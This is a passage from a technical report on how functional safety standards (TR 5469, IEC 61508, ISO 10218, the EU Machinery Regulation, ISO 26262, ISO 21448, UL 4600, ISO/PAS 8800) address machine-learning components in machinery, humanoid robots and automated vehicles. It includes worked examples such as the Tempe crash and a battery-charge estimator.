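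Another problem is drift, when conditions in use move away from those in the training data. A new type of sensor or different lighting can cause it. A model that passed every test at installation may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

The problem is less severe in some cases. Existing standards for sensors that detect people break the task into measurable requirements, such as how many pixels or samples must return a value within a given tolerance. TR 5469 notes that developers can use these requirements with any underlying technology. Engineers can also sometimes extract what a simple model has learned, check it and rewrite it as ordinary software.

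Several of these concerns resemble objections to programmable controllers in the 1980s, when engineers also worried about hidden faults and opaque logic. Those engineers could write down what a shutdown program was supposed to do, but they lacked mature methods for checking the program against that description. Software engineers later developed those methods. For many learned components, however, nobody can write a complete description of what the component is supposed to do.

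*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, concluded that developers would have to fill the resulting gap with alternative safety arguments. British regulators allow a developer to argue from first principles where no recognised standard exists, which amounts to writing a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The working group also warned that there were no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI, so a developer cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

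### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 offers an example of how to classify AI in safety systems, using two scales. One of them, the technology class, concerns how well developers can show that a component has the required properties:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are sufficient. A simple formula whose coefficients engineers have set by hand belongs here.
- **Class II:** existing standards are insufficient, but additional methods can make up the difference.
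- **Class III:** no known combination of methods is sufficient.

A single product may contain components of more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, because reviewers can check them like any other code, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

The other scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
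|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make decisions automatically, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
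| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

A developer of a class I component can follow existing standards at every level. A class II component at levels A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines existing methods with additional ones. Class III has no suitable set at these levels. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class, because safety depends on the separation. The table allows a system to keep learning in use only at level D.

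Steimers and Bömer criticised this scheme while it was still a draft. They objected that the classes depend on compliance with functional safety standards rather than on features of the technology itself, even though TR 5469 exists because those standards do not deal properly with AI. The published definitions still have this weakness. A developer cannot tell whether a neural network is class II or class III by examining it, because the class depends on whether the experts accept that the additional methods are good enough, so an unchanged network could move from class III to class II.

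They also pointed out that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the machine is. A camera guarding a press that could sever a hand and a camera guarding a slow conveyor would both be at level A1. Engineers therefore still need a conventional risk assessment and a SIL alongside the classification.

### Surrounding AI with conventional protection

Much of the practical advice in TR 5469 is about designing systems so that their safety does not depend entirely on the learned component. One option is a monitor that checks the AI's inputs or outputs and, if something looks wrong, hands control to a conventional backup controller or switches off the power. Another is a supervisor that keeps the AI within fixed limits. For example, the AI might set a reactor's temperature, but only within a range enforced by conventional software. Developers can also run several learned models and have them vote.

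The backup and the supervisor make safety easier to prove. If conventional equipment can prevent an accident whatever the AI does, engineers can apply IEC 61508 to that equipment and need to prove much less about the AI.

Not every system allows this. Cutting the power makes a press safe, but not an aircraft in flight. If the limits are too tight, the AI just copies the limiter and brings no benefit. Heavy or fast-moving equipment may cross a limit before a correction takes effect, so engineers have to calculate which states the system can still recover from. There may also be no simple way to check the AI's output. If a factory needs a neural network to distinguish a person from a stack of boxes, a conventional monitor cannot easily detect the network's mistakes.

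Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. Models that share training data may all miss the same unusual case, so TR 5469 recommends varying the data, the sensors and the development teams. Human supervisors can also make mistakes. In one of TR 5469's examples, a driver sees an automated car moving very cautiously, does not realise there is black ice on the road, and takes over at the wrong time.

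### Three systems classified

The hypothetical camera from the first section, which stops a metal press when a hand comes near, is clearly usage level A1, because the learned model decides whether to stop the press and a wrong decision can injure someone directly. A neural network would be class II if its developers could find enough additional evidence, for example from carefully designed test data and monitoring of unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise it would be class III, and TR 5469 would offer no accepted way to use it here. Either way, training would have to end before the press went into service.

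The second system is an AI controller that adjusts the flow of chemicals into a reactor, with a separate conventional trip that shuts the reactor down at high pressure. The controller belongs at level C rather than level D. It is not part of the safety function, but it can affect how often the trip has to act, which TR 5469 gives as an example of level C.

Suppose the trip fails once in every 200 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the old controller let the pressure rise too high once in 10 years, an accident was expected once in 2,000 years. If the AI controller does so once a year, an accident is expected once in 200 years, or 10 times as often, even though the trip is as reliable as before. The plant's owner would therefore need evidence about how often the AI causes dangerous pressures, but far less than if the AI were the only protection.

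A controller that keeps adapting while it runs is the hardest to classify. Its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested, so it would probably be class III. The classification table in TR 5469 allows learning in use only at level D, where the controller could not affect safety. Most controllers of dangerous equipment can affect safety, so they would be at level C or higher. The text of TR 5469 is a little less strict and advises only that developers consider such systems very carefully before using them at levels A to C.

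| System | Usage level | Likely class | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a press | A1 | II or III | Strong evidence about the model itself |
| AI controller behind a conventional trip | C | II or III | A proven trip, and evidence of how often the AI makes it act |
| Self-adapting controller | C, or A1 if safety depends on it | III | Separation good enough for level D, or learning switched off in service |

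### Ladkin's objection

The most detailed criticism of TR 5469 also concerns the self-adapting controller. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argued that the report's basic picture of an AI system does not fit adaptive control, even though adaptive control was one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a self-adapting controller, in which a neural network changed how the aircraft responded to the pilot's commands. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces, for example through battle damage.

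According to Ladkin, TR 5469 assumes a system in which a model stores knowledge and a separate algorithm consults it to produce something like a prediction. The AI is confined to the model, and the algorithm is ordinary software that developers can check under IEC 61508. An adaptive controller does not divide up this way, because the part that would correspond to the algorithm contains the neural network. That part also sends commands directly to the aircraft's control surfaces and engines, so an error may cause a crash. Ladkin concluded that TR 5469 would not adequately cover the safety of adaptive controllers.

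Ladkin seems to have quoted from a draft, and the published version meets part of the objection. It now describes a model that does the computing itself, with parameters that hold what it has learned, rather than an algorithm that consults a model. This description could apply to a neural network in a controller. A note beside the main diagram says that the diagram omits feedback loops in systems closely tied to their surroundings. Another passage describes mathematical methods for keeping a moving system within a safe region.

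Ladkin's conclusion still holds despite these changes. A note that the diagram omits feedback gives engineers no method for assessing a system built around feedback, and the classification table still has no category for a controller that learns in use and affects safety. The methods for enforcing a safe region do help, but they work by adding conventional protection around the controller. A damaged aircraft that only the adaptive controller can fly may have no conventional controller to fall back on.

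### From guidance to requirements

TR 5469 sets no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may treat such documents as evidence of good practice. SC 42 is writing the requirements in a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements in May 2024, four months after publishing TR 5469. Part 3, which gives examples of application, had not yet reached its approval vote when the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, nearly two years after the project began.

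IEC is revising IEC 61508 at the same time. In 2022 Steimers and Bömer reported that the revision was not due to cover AI, but the plan has since changed. The draft scope of part 1, which the British standards body BSI published for comment in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, uses the three classes from TR 5469. The third edition would apply to class I software in the normal way, but to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to class III software, although engineers could still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

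Sources disagree about how far the revision has got. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a British industry group whose members help revise the standard, gives early 2026 as the expected date for the voting draft and early 2027 for publication. But according to the cover of the voting draft of part 3, on software, IEC circulated it on 21 February 2025 and the vote closed on 16 May 2025. The association may mean a second voting draft, or its page may be out of date.

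The revision has since reached a final vote on part 1, which IEC closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue still listed the third edition as in development at that point. If the vote was favourable, the six-week limit for publication means part 1 could appear around the end of December 2026, more than 16 years after the second edition.

Procedure explains part of the second lag. The first vote on the software draft took 12 weeks, but the final vote on part 1 closed 18 months later. TR 5469 took nearly four years to write, and work on the requirements formally began only after it was finished. But a faster committee would still have had to decide what evidence is enough for a class II component at each SIL, which TR 5469 does not specify.

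Guidance came about 20 years after first use, if NASA's experimental flights in the early 2000s count, and the wait for requirements is longer. The lag is shorter if only commercial products count. A lag measured from accidents is harder to estimate for industrial plants, because the fatal failures of automated perception that Ladkin describes all happened on roads.

If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, makers of class II systems, such as the press camera, will have to wait to use it. The new edition would cover their products only in combination with TS 22440, which they could not yet buy. Makers of conventional controllers could use the new edition immediately.

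## Industrial robots and humanoids: ISO 10218 and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for factory robots and applies the general methods of functional safety to them. ISO published it 31 years after the first factory robot entered use. The current edition, from February 2025, is poorly suited to humanoid robots, which fall over when someone cuts their power, and to machines that rely on a learned model to keep people safe. EU requirements for such models take effect on 20 January 2027, but there is not yet a harmonised standard for meeting them.

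### The first lag

In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, a Unimate arm, at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a machine. The first recorded death came in January 1979, when a robot's arm struck Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. In July 1981 a robot at a Kawasaki plant in Japan killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker. Opening the gate in the fence around the robot would have cut the robot's power, but Urada had apparently climbed over the fence.

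The first American standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, followed in 1986, and the first edition of ISO 10218 in 1992. The international standard therefore came 31 years after robots were first used and 13 years after the first death. Much of the delay was probably because few factories had robots before the late 1970s. Little of it was due to a lack of knowledge, since the Kawasaki robot already had the kind of fence that the standards later specified.

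ISO revised the standard in 2006, 2011 and 2025. The last revision took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). That is more than twice ISO's current 36-month limit.

### Fences and power cuts

The older rules assume that a factory can make a robot safe by keeping people away from it with a fence, or by switching it off with an interlocked gate, a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or an emergency stop button.

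Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on. IEC 60204-1, the usual standard for electrical equipment on machines, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1.

Cutting the power is popular partly because engineers can easily show that it works. They fit two heavy-duty switches, called contactors, either of which can disconnect the supply, and a safety controller checks both. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens example in which the whole chain, from button to contactors, fails dangerously about once in 81 million hours, a rate within SIL 3.

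Collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, slow down as someone approaches or limit how hard they can push. If something goes wrong, they still depend on the same fallback, in which the controller cuts the power and brakes hold the arm in place.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

A humanoid carries its weight high above two small feet and stays upright only because sensors measure its lean and software keeps correcting the joint motors. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the joints go slack and the robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. It therefore needs to keep its motors powered while it stops.

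Stopping is also harder for a humanoid than for an arm. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down first, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. Braking too hard can topple it. Unlike a press, which stays safe with its power off, a stopped humanoid still needs energy and computation to balance, so a software fault, a failed sensor or a flat battery could bring it down minutes later.

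Hand-written balance software would have this problem too. Developers often train balance controllers in simulation, which adds the difficulties of a learned component. Such a controller is part of the safety function, which is usage level A1 in TR 5469, and no standard yet specifies the evidence required for a neural network at that level.

### The Siemens feasibility study

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out how much of a humanoid's stop they could assess with existing standards. They put a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, where it walked between two stations and moved a one-inch cube. Conveyors closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

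When someone breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. Software on the robot's own computer receives the command and has the walking controller keep the robot standing still. If the radio messages stop arriving, a timer triggers the same response. The robot is not allowed to move again until a person resets the system.

Engineers can use ordinary methods to certify the kind of equipment used outside the robot, so the study could isolate the parts they cannot certify that way. These were the robot's computer, which is not safety-rated hardware, and its proprietary balance software.

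| Step | Time | Can existing standards cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Yes |
| Controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Radio message travels to the robot | 30–39 ms | Yes |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | No |

The slowest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the part that engineers can certify accounts for only a tenth of a second. ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed someone covers about 1.8 metres before the robot stops, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them. The total includes the measured radio delay, but the timer allows a delay of up to 192 milliseconds, which would raise the total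 to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres.

The team also cut the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because 12 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Ding and colleagues left tests of false alarms, repeated restarts and stopping distance at different speeds to a later study, and they do not claim that the complete system meets SIL 3.

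The robot's halt has been tentatively compared to a category 1 stop. It looks more like category 2 because the power stays on afterwards, and IEC 60204-1 does not accept category 2 for an emergency stop. If the halt is category 2, better reliability data would not be enough for certification, and the rule would have to change.

Three of the four Siemens researchers and others have also trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely, so that a backup controller can take over in time. This could prevent falls, but Ding and colleagues point out that certifiers need a failure rate, which the network's confidence doesn't provide.

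### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for humanoids and other self-balancing industrial robots. According to the proposal, which BSI published, companies were already using such robots, but no existing standard fitted them. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not cover factories.

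ISO 25785-1 was at the working-draft stage in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had sent out a committee draft for comment. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The translation, votes and publication that follow a committee draft ordinarily take about 45 weeks, so publication before mid-2027 is unlikely.

The draft covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Part 2, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will be a separate project. The committee will also have to decide what evidence shows that a balance controller is reliable enough, a question Ding and colleagues could not settle.

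Even so, this lag may be much shorter than the first. Agility Robotics put humanoids into commercial service at a warehouse in Georgia in 2024, so a standard in 2027 would come about three years later. The lag would be about seven years if measured from around 2020, when four-legged inspection robots went on sale.

### Learned behaviour in ISO 10218 and earlier guidance

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes explicit many functional safety requirements that the previous edition only implied, but it has no comparable rules for learned behaviour. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine, and part 2 covers the finished application or cell, but machine learning does not appear in the scope of either part.

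A robot that uses a learned model to choose how to grip a box can still comply, because its fence and speed limits work whatever the model chooses. If people's safety depends on the model itself, the manufacturer has to show that it is as reliable as any other safety function, but has no method designed for learned models to do so.

Earlier guidance did not address this problem either. TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), a short Technical Report on including machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, acknowledged that machinery safety had not dealt with the subject before. The report excludes machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that use AI, such as sensors, so it does not cover a camera that stops a press. In one of its examples, a robot packs items of different sizes onto a pallet, and the learning has no effect on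 safety.

An American report, ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (B11.TR10, 2020), had already addressed the harder subject of AI that performs safety functions. It is also meant to help safety engineers, who know the machine's hazards, work with data scientists who may know nothing about the machine. ANSI's summary lists no exclusions, but the report is only guidance.

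### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It addresses machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and its main demands on them are:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
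- The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- An autonomous machine of this kind must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
- Its software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

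These are goals, with no failure rates or test methods attached. EU product law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards.

An independent assessor, called a notified body, must also examine any safety function that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour. The Regulation treats the lack of harmonised standards as one possible reason to put a dangerous category of machinery under this rule. The Commission may later move a category to the less strict list, where manufacturers can assess their own products if they follow a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. Makers of learned safety systems therefore have a commercial reason to want a standard. Until there is one, notified bodies must judge their products without agreed criteria.

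It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that it does, because the sophisticated behaviour comes from machine learning either way. Parts of the Regulation suggest otherwise, since they require manufacturers to foresee how behaviour will evolve after the machine goes on the market. The answer may make little difference to the press camera for now. Devices that detect people are on the less strict list, but their makers still need a notified body when there is no suitable standard. If one becomes available, the two readings will lead to different procedures.

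Humanoids raise a separate difficulty because they can fall when they lose power. The Regulation requires machines to cut the power to their motors after a normal stop, unless operation requires the power to stay on and the machine monitors the stop. Machines must also not fall over, and a power failure must not create a hazard. A humanoid with a flat battery could break both of these last two rules. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation requires the design to come as close as possible, so a manufacturer could still argue that a padded robot, or one that collapses slowly, complies.

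### Standards that missed their date

CEN-CENELEC (2023) expected the Commission's request for harmonised standards in early 2024, but the Commission adopted it on 20 January 2025, 19 months after the Regulation became law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) gave the committees one year, compared with ISO's limit of three years, to adopt standards for self-evolving safety functions and update those for robots.

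The committees missed the deadline for some of the work, according to *New Machinery Regulation*, a status page that the compliance software company IBF Solutions updated in October 2026. More than 800 harmonised standards exist under the old directive, and the Commission planned to carry most of them over before the end of 2026, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements. These will help makers of conventional machines, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no harmonised standards for AI were available under the Regulation. Even the standard on protecting safety data from tampering, prEN 50742, was still a draft when *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) tested its proposed security levels on wireless equipment.

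If this continues, the lag measured from the date of legal need will begin on 20 January 2027.

### How the 2026 amendment changed the rules

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were also due to apply to machinery with AI safety components. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, complained that the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation created "confusing and tangled requirements". In July 2026 the European Union amended both laws, and most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery.

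The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the AI Act's postponed date for AI in products. In principle, a manufacturer will then need one conformity assessment where it might have needed two.

Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption of conformity. This helps only once the AI Act's standards are ready, and they are also late. The amendment also adds to the machinery committees' work, because the Commission requested AI standards from them in January 2025, before anyone had drafted the requirements that will apply in 2028.

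## Road vehicles: from ISO 26262 to ISO/PAS 8800

Between 2011 and 2025, ISO and the American safety organisation UL published five documents that bear on automated driving, without waiting for a complete standard on machine learning. Each covers part of the problem, and three first came out as interim deliverables. This gave engineers guidance years sooner, but none of the five sets a limit on how often a learned component may miss a pedestrian.

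| Document | Published | What it deals with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011, revised 2018 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Crashes in which nothing is broken |
| ISO 21448 | PAS in 2019, full standard in 2022 | Hazards from the limits of sensors, software and specifications | How to set targets for each component |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | What counts as good enough |
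| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components in cars | Hazards and targets for the whole vehicle |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Complete automated driving systems | Systems already in use or development |

### What ISO 26262 covers

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to production cars. Engineers identify the hazards a malfunction could cause, then rate each one by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Minor hazards need only ordinary quality management.

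In this scheme, the safeguard a hazard needs depends heavily on whether the driver can correct the failure. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system. No driver could control a sudden, violent turn of the wheel, so that hazard needs an ASIL D safeguard, which can be a simple limit on steering force that doesn't need a camera. A driver can correct a gentle drift, however, so one such failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and the carmaker can demonstrate that rate in road tests.

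This division stops working when the driver is no longer watching. The industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the driver has to watch the road at all times. At level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, and at level 4 the car needs no driver within set limits, such as a particular city. From level 3 up, the cameras and the software that interprets their images must themselves be very reliable.

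ISO 26262 is a poor fit for such software because it takes the specification as given and addresses departures from it. If nobody has specified that a car should slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned. Developers following the standard are also supposed to correct every error they find. Suppose the specification requires a car to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre. Intensive testing will always reveal failures, which developers can make rarer but cannot eliminate.

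### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

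| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
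| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was nearly 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Braking at about a quarter of the system's limit would have stopped it in time. But according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time its classification changed, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

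Uber had also restricted the braking. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because both radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's software also delayed emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard, in case of a false alarm. If it could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

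That second probably mattered. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it about 21 metres after the brakes took hold. Immediate full braking might have stopped the car just short of her, and would at least have made the impact much slower than the actual 39 mph. Volvo simulated its own system in 20 versions of the crash. The system avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

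Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its software worked as designed, so a search for malfunctions would have missed the main technical problems.

Measures other than better perception standards might also have helped. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

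Few standards applied to the car that day. ISO 26262 was for production vehicles. The engineering society SAE had defined the levels of automation and, in 2015, issued guidelines for road tests. These covered the training and supervision of test operators but set no performance criteria. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had published voluntary guidance on 12 topics, but it included no method for checking whether a developer's approach was adequate. No federal standard required emergency braking, so Uber did not violate one when it let Volvo's emergency braking system switch off.

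### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. Some come from a gap in the specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for people crossing mid-block. Others come from the limits of the technology, such as a sensor system that cannot tell a person pushing a bicycle from a vehicle.

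Developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, for example low sun or an unusual posture. They change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test again. They also have to search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and keep searching after the car goes on sale.

ISO/PAS 21448 came out in January 2019, ten months after the Tempe crash, but work on it had started well before the crash. It mainly covered driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, where a human could still step in. The full standard, published in 2022, extended to level 5 and added an annex on machine learning. Makers of driver assistance systems therefore had guidance three years before the committee settled the harder cases.

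For automated driving, ISO 21448 suggests that developers start with an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and divide it into performance targets for each component. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this. It also doesn't apply to learned components that aren't used to perceive the car's surroundings, such as a model that tunes the engine.

### Safety cases under UL 4600

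UL developed UL 4600 with Edge Case Research, an autonomous-systems safety company, and published it in April 2020. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case. The developer starts with a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this part of the city by day and night", and divides it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. One of these might be that the car detects people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Test results, design reviews and records from the road would all count as evidence.

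The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It does not prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. An assessor independent of the development team checks whether the developer's safety argument is coherent. After the car enters service, the developer must monitor whether the argument's assumptions remain true.

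Requiring a safety case suits a technology that nobody can yet write a fixed set of tests for, and it lets a developer change its methods without waiting for the committee to revise the standard. But the result depends heavily on the assessor, because two assessors could reasonably disagree about how much evidence is enough. A long, well-organised argument can also still rest on a false assumption. A safety case for Uber would have had to justify the assumption that one operator would stay alert for a whole shift.

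UL 4600 would have been only partly relevant to Uber's car, even if it had existed. The NTSB noted that UL was writing it for finished products at levels 4 and 5 and did not expect to include comprehensive guidance on testing prototypes.

### How AMLAS builds the argument for a learned component

A safety case for a whole car needs a section on each learned component, and UL 4600 does not set out a procedure for writing one. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) does. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, summarise its six stages. For a hypothetical pedestrian detector, they would work roughly as follows:

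1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the car, the roads it will use and the detector's job, and give the detector its share of the car's safety requirements.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into terms that a machine-learning team can use, such as the share of pedestrians that the model may miss at 50 metres.
3. **Data.** They specify what the training and test data must contain, and justify the choice.
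4. **Learning.** The team trains the model, records its design decisions and runs its own tests.
5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the model against the requirements from stage 2.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car, test the two together in realistic situations and log any errors.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, which the team fills in with evidence. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For instance, if the model misses too many people at night, the team may need to collect more data.

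The data stage includes tests for four properties. Data are *relevant* if they match the conditions of use, for example because they come from the same model of camera. They are *accurate* if the labels are correct, *balanced* if the mix of cases is appropriate, and *complete* if they cover the whole range of conditions. A completeness check on Uber's data might have tested whether they included people pushing bicycles across unlit or partly lit roads.

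AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to inspect, so developers must show instead that the simulator behaves like the real world and that training explores enough situations. Imrie and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, for which safety and performance targets are easy to write down. A simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination on at least 60 per cent of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones.

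Both versions assume the safety requirements from stage 1 are correct and leave the wider safety case to justify them. If those requirements are wrong, a team could complete all six stages and still produce a dangerous detector.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 works

ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar ideas within the car industry's standards. BSI's original proposal, *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, aimed to fill ISO 26262's gaps on AI and to build on TR 5469, the general guidance on AI and functional safety, which was then still a draft. The published text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to cover faults in AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their limitations. It also covers uses that ISO 21448 leaves out, including the engine model.

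ISO/PAS 8800 contains few detailed requirements. Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and is changing too quickly, for the committee to specify what would make the remaining risk acceptable. Developers must instead build an argument that the remaining risk in their own project is acceptable.

The work starts with requirements from the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who have already analysed its hazards under the other standards. The AI team refines these requirements into measurable properties, such as error rates under stated conditions. If the model cannot meet them, the two groups have to renegotiate, and might add another kind of sensor or restrict the function to good weather.

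ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets their own life cycle. The team analyses how gaps or errors in the data could lead to a hazard, writes requirements for the data, and then designs, collects, checks and maintains the dataset. This was an advance for the industry. In November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that automotive standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life cycle.

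The evidence from data, design, testing and safety analysis goes into an *assurance argument*, which is in effect the AI system's part of the safety case. The argument has to stay valid after the car is sold, so manufacturers collect data from cars on the road, look for new risks and review the argument periodically. If they retrain the model, they must validate and approve it again before sending it to customers.

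### A worked example: estimating battery charge

An electric car can't measure its battery's charge directly, so it has to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery until it overheats and releases gas into the cabin. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) examines how an independent assessor could apply ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature.

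They put a simple conventional monitor around the network, one of the arrangements that TR 5469 recommends. The monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that might lead to overheating. ISO 26262 covers the monitor and any ordinary software that prepares the network's inputs, while PAS 8800 covers the network. The monitor handles only some of the network's possible errors, so the assessor also needs evidence about the network's training data and its behaviour in use.

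To gather some of this evidence, the researchers corrupted the inputs. Computers store each reading as 64 binary digits, and the researchers forced one digit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 through a whole discharge of the battery. Some of these faults made the estimates badly wrong. Voltage faults did the most damage and temperature faults the least, which an engineer could not have predicted from the data alone, because forcing digits to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs.

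One fault in the voltage reading had little effect until the charge fell below about 44 per cent. The fault forced one digit to 1, but that digit was already 1 at higher voltages. A short test on a nearly full battery would have missed the problem.

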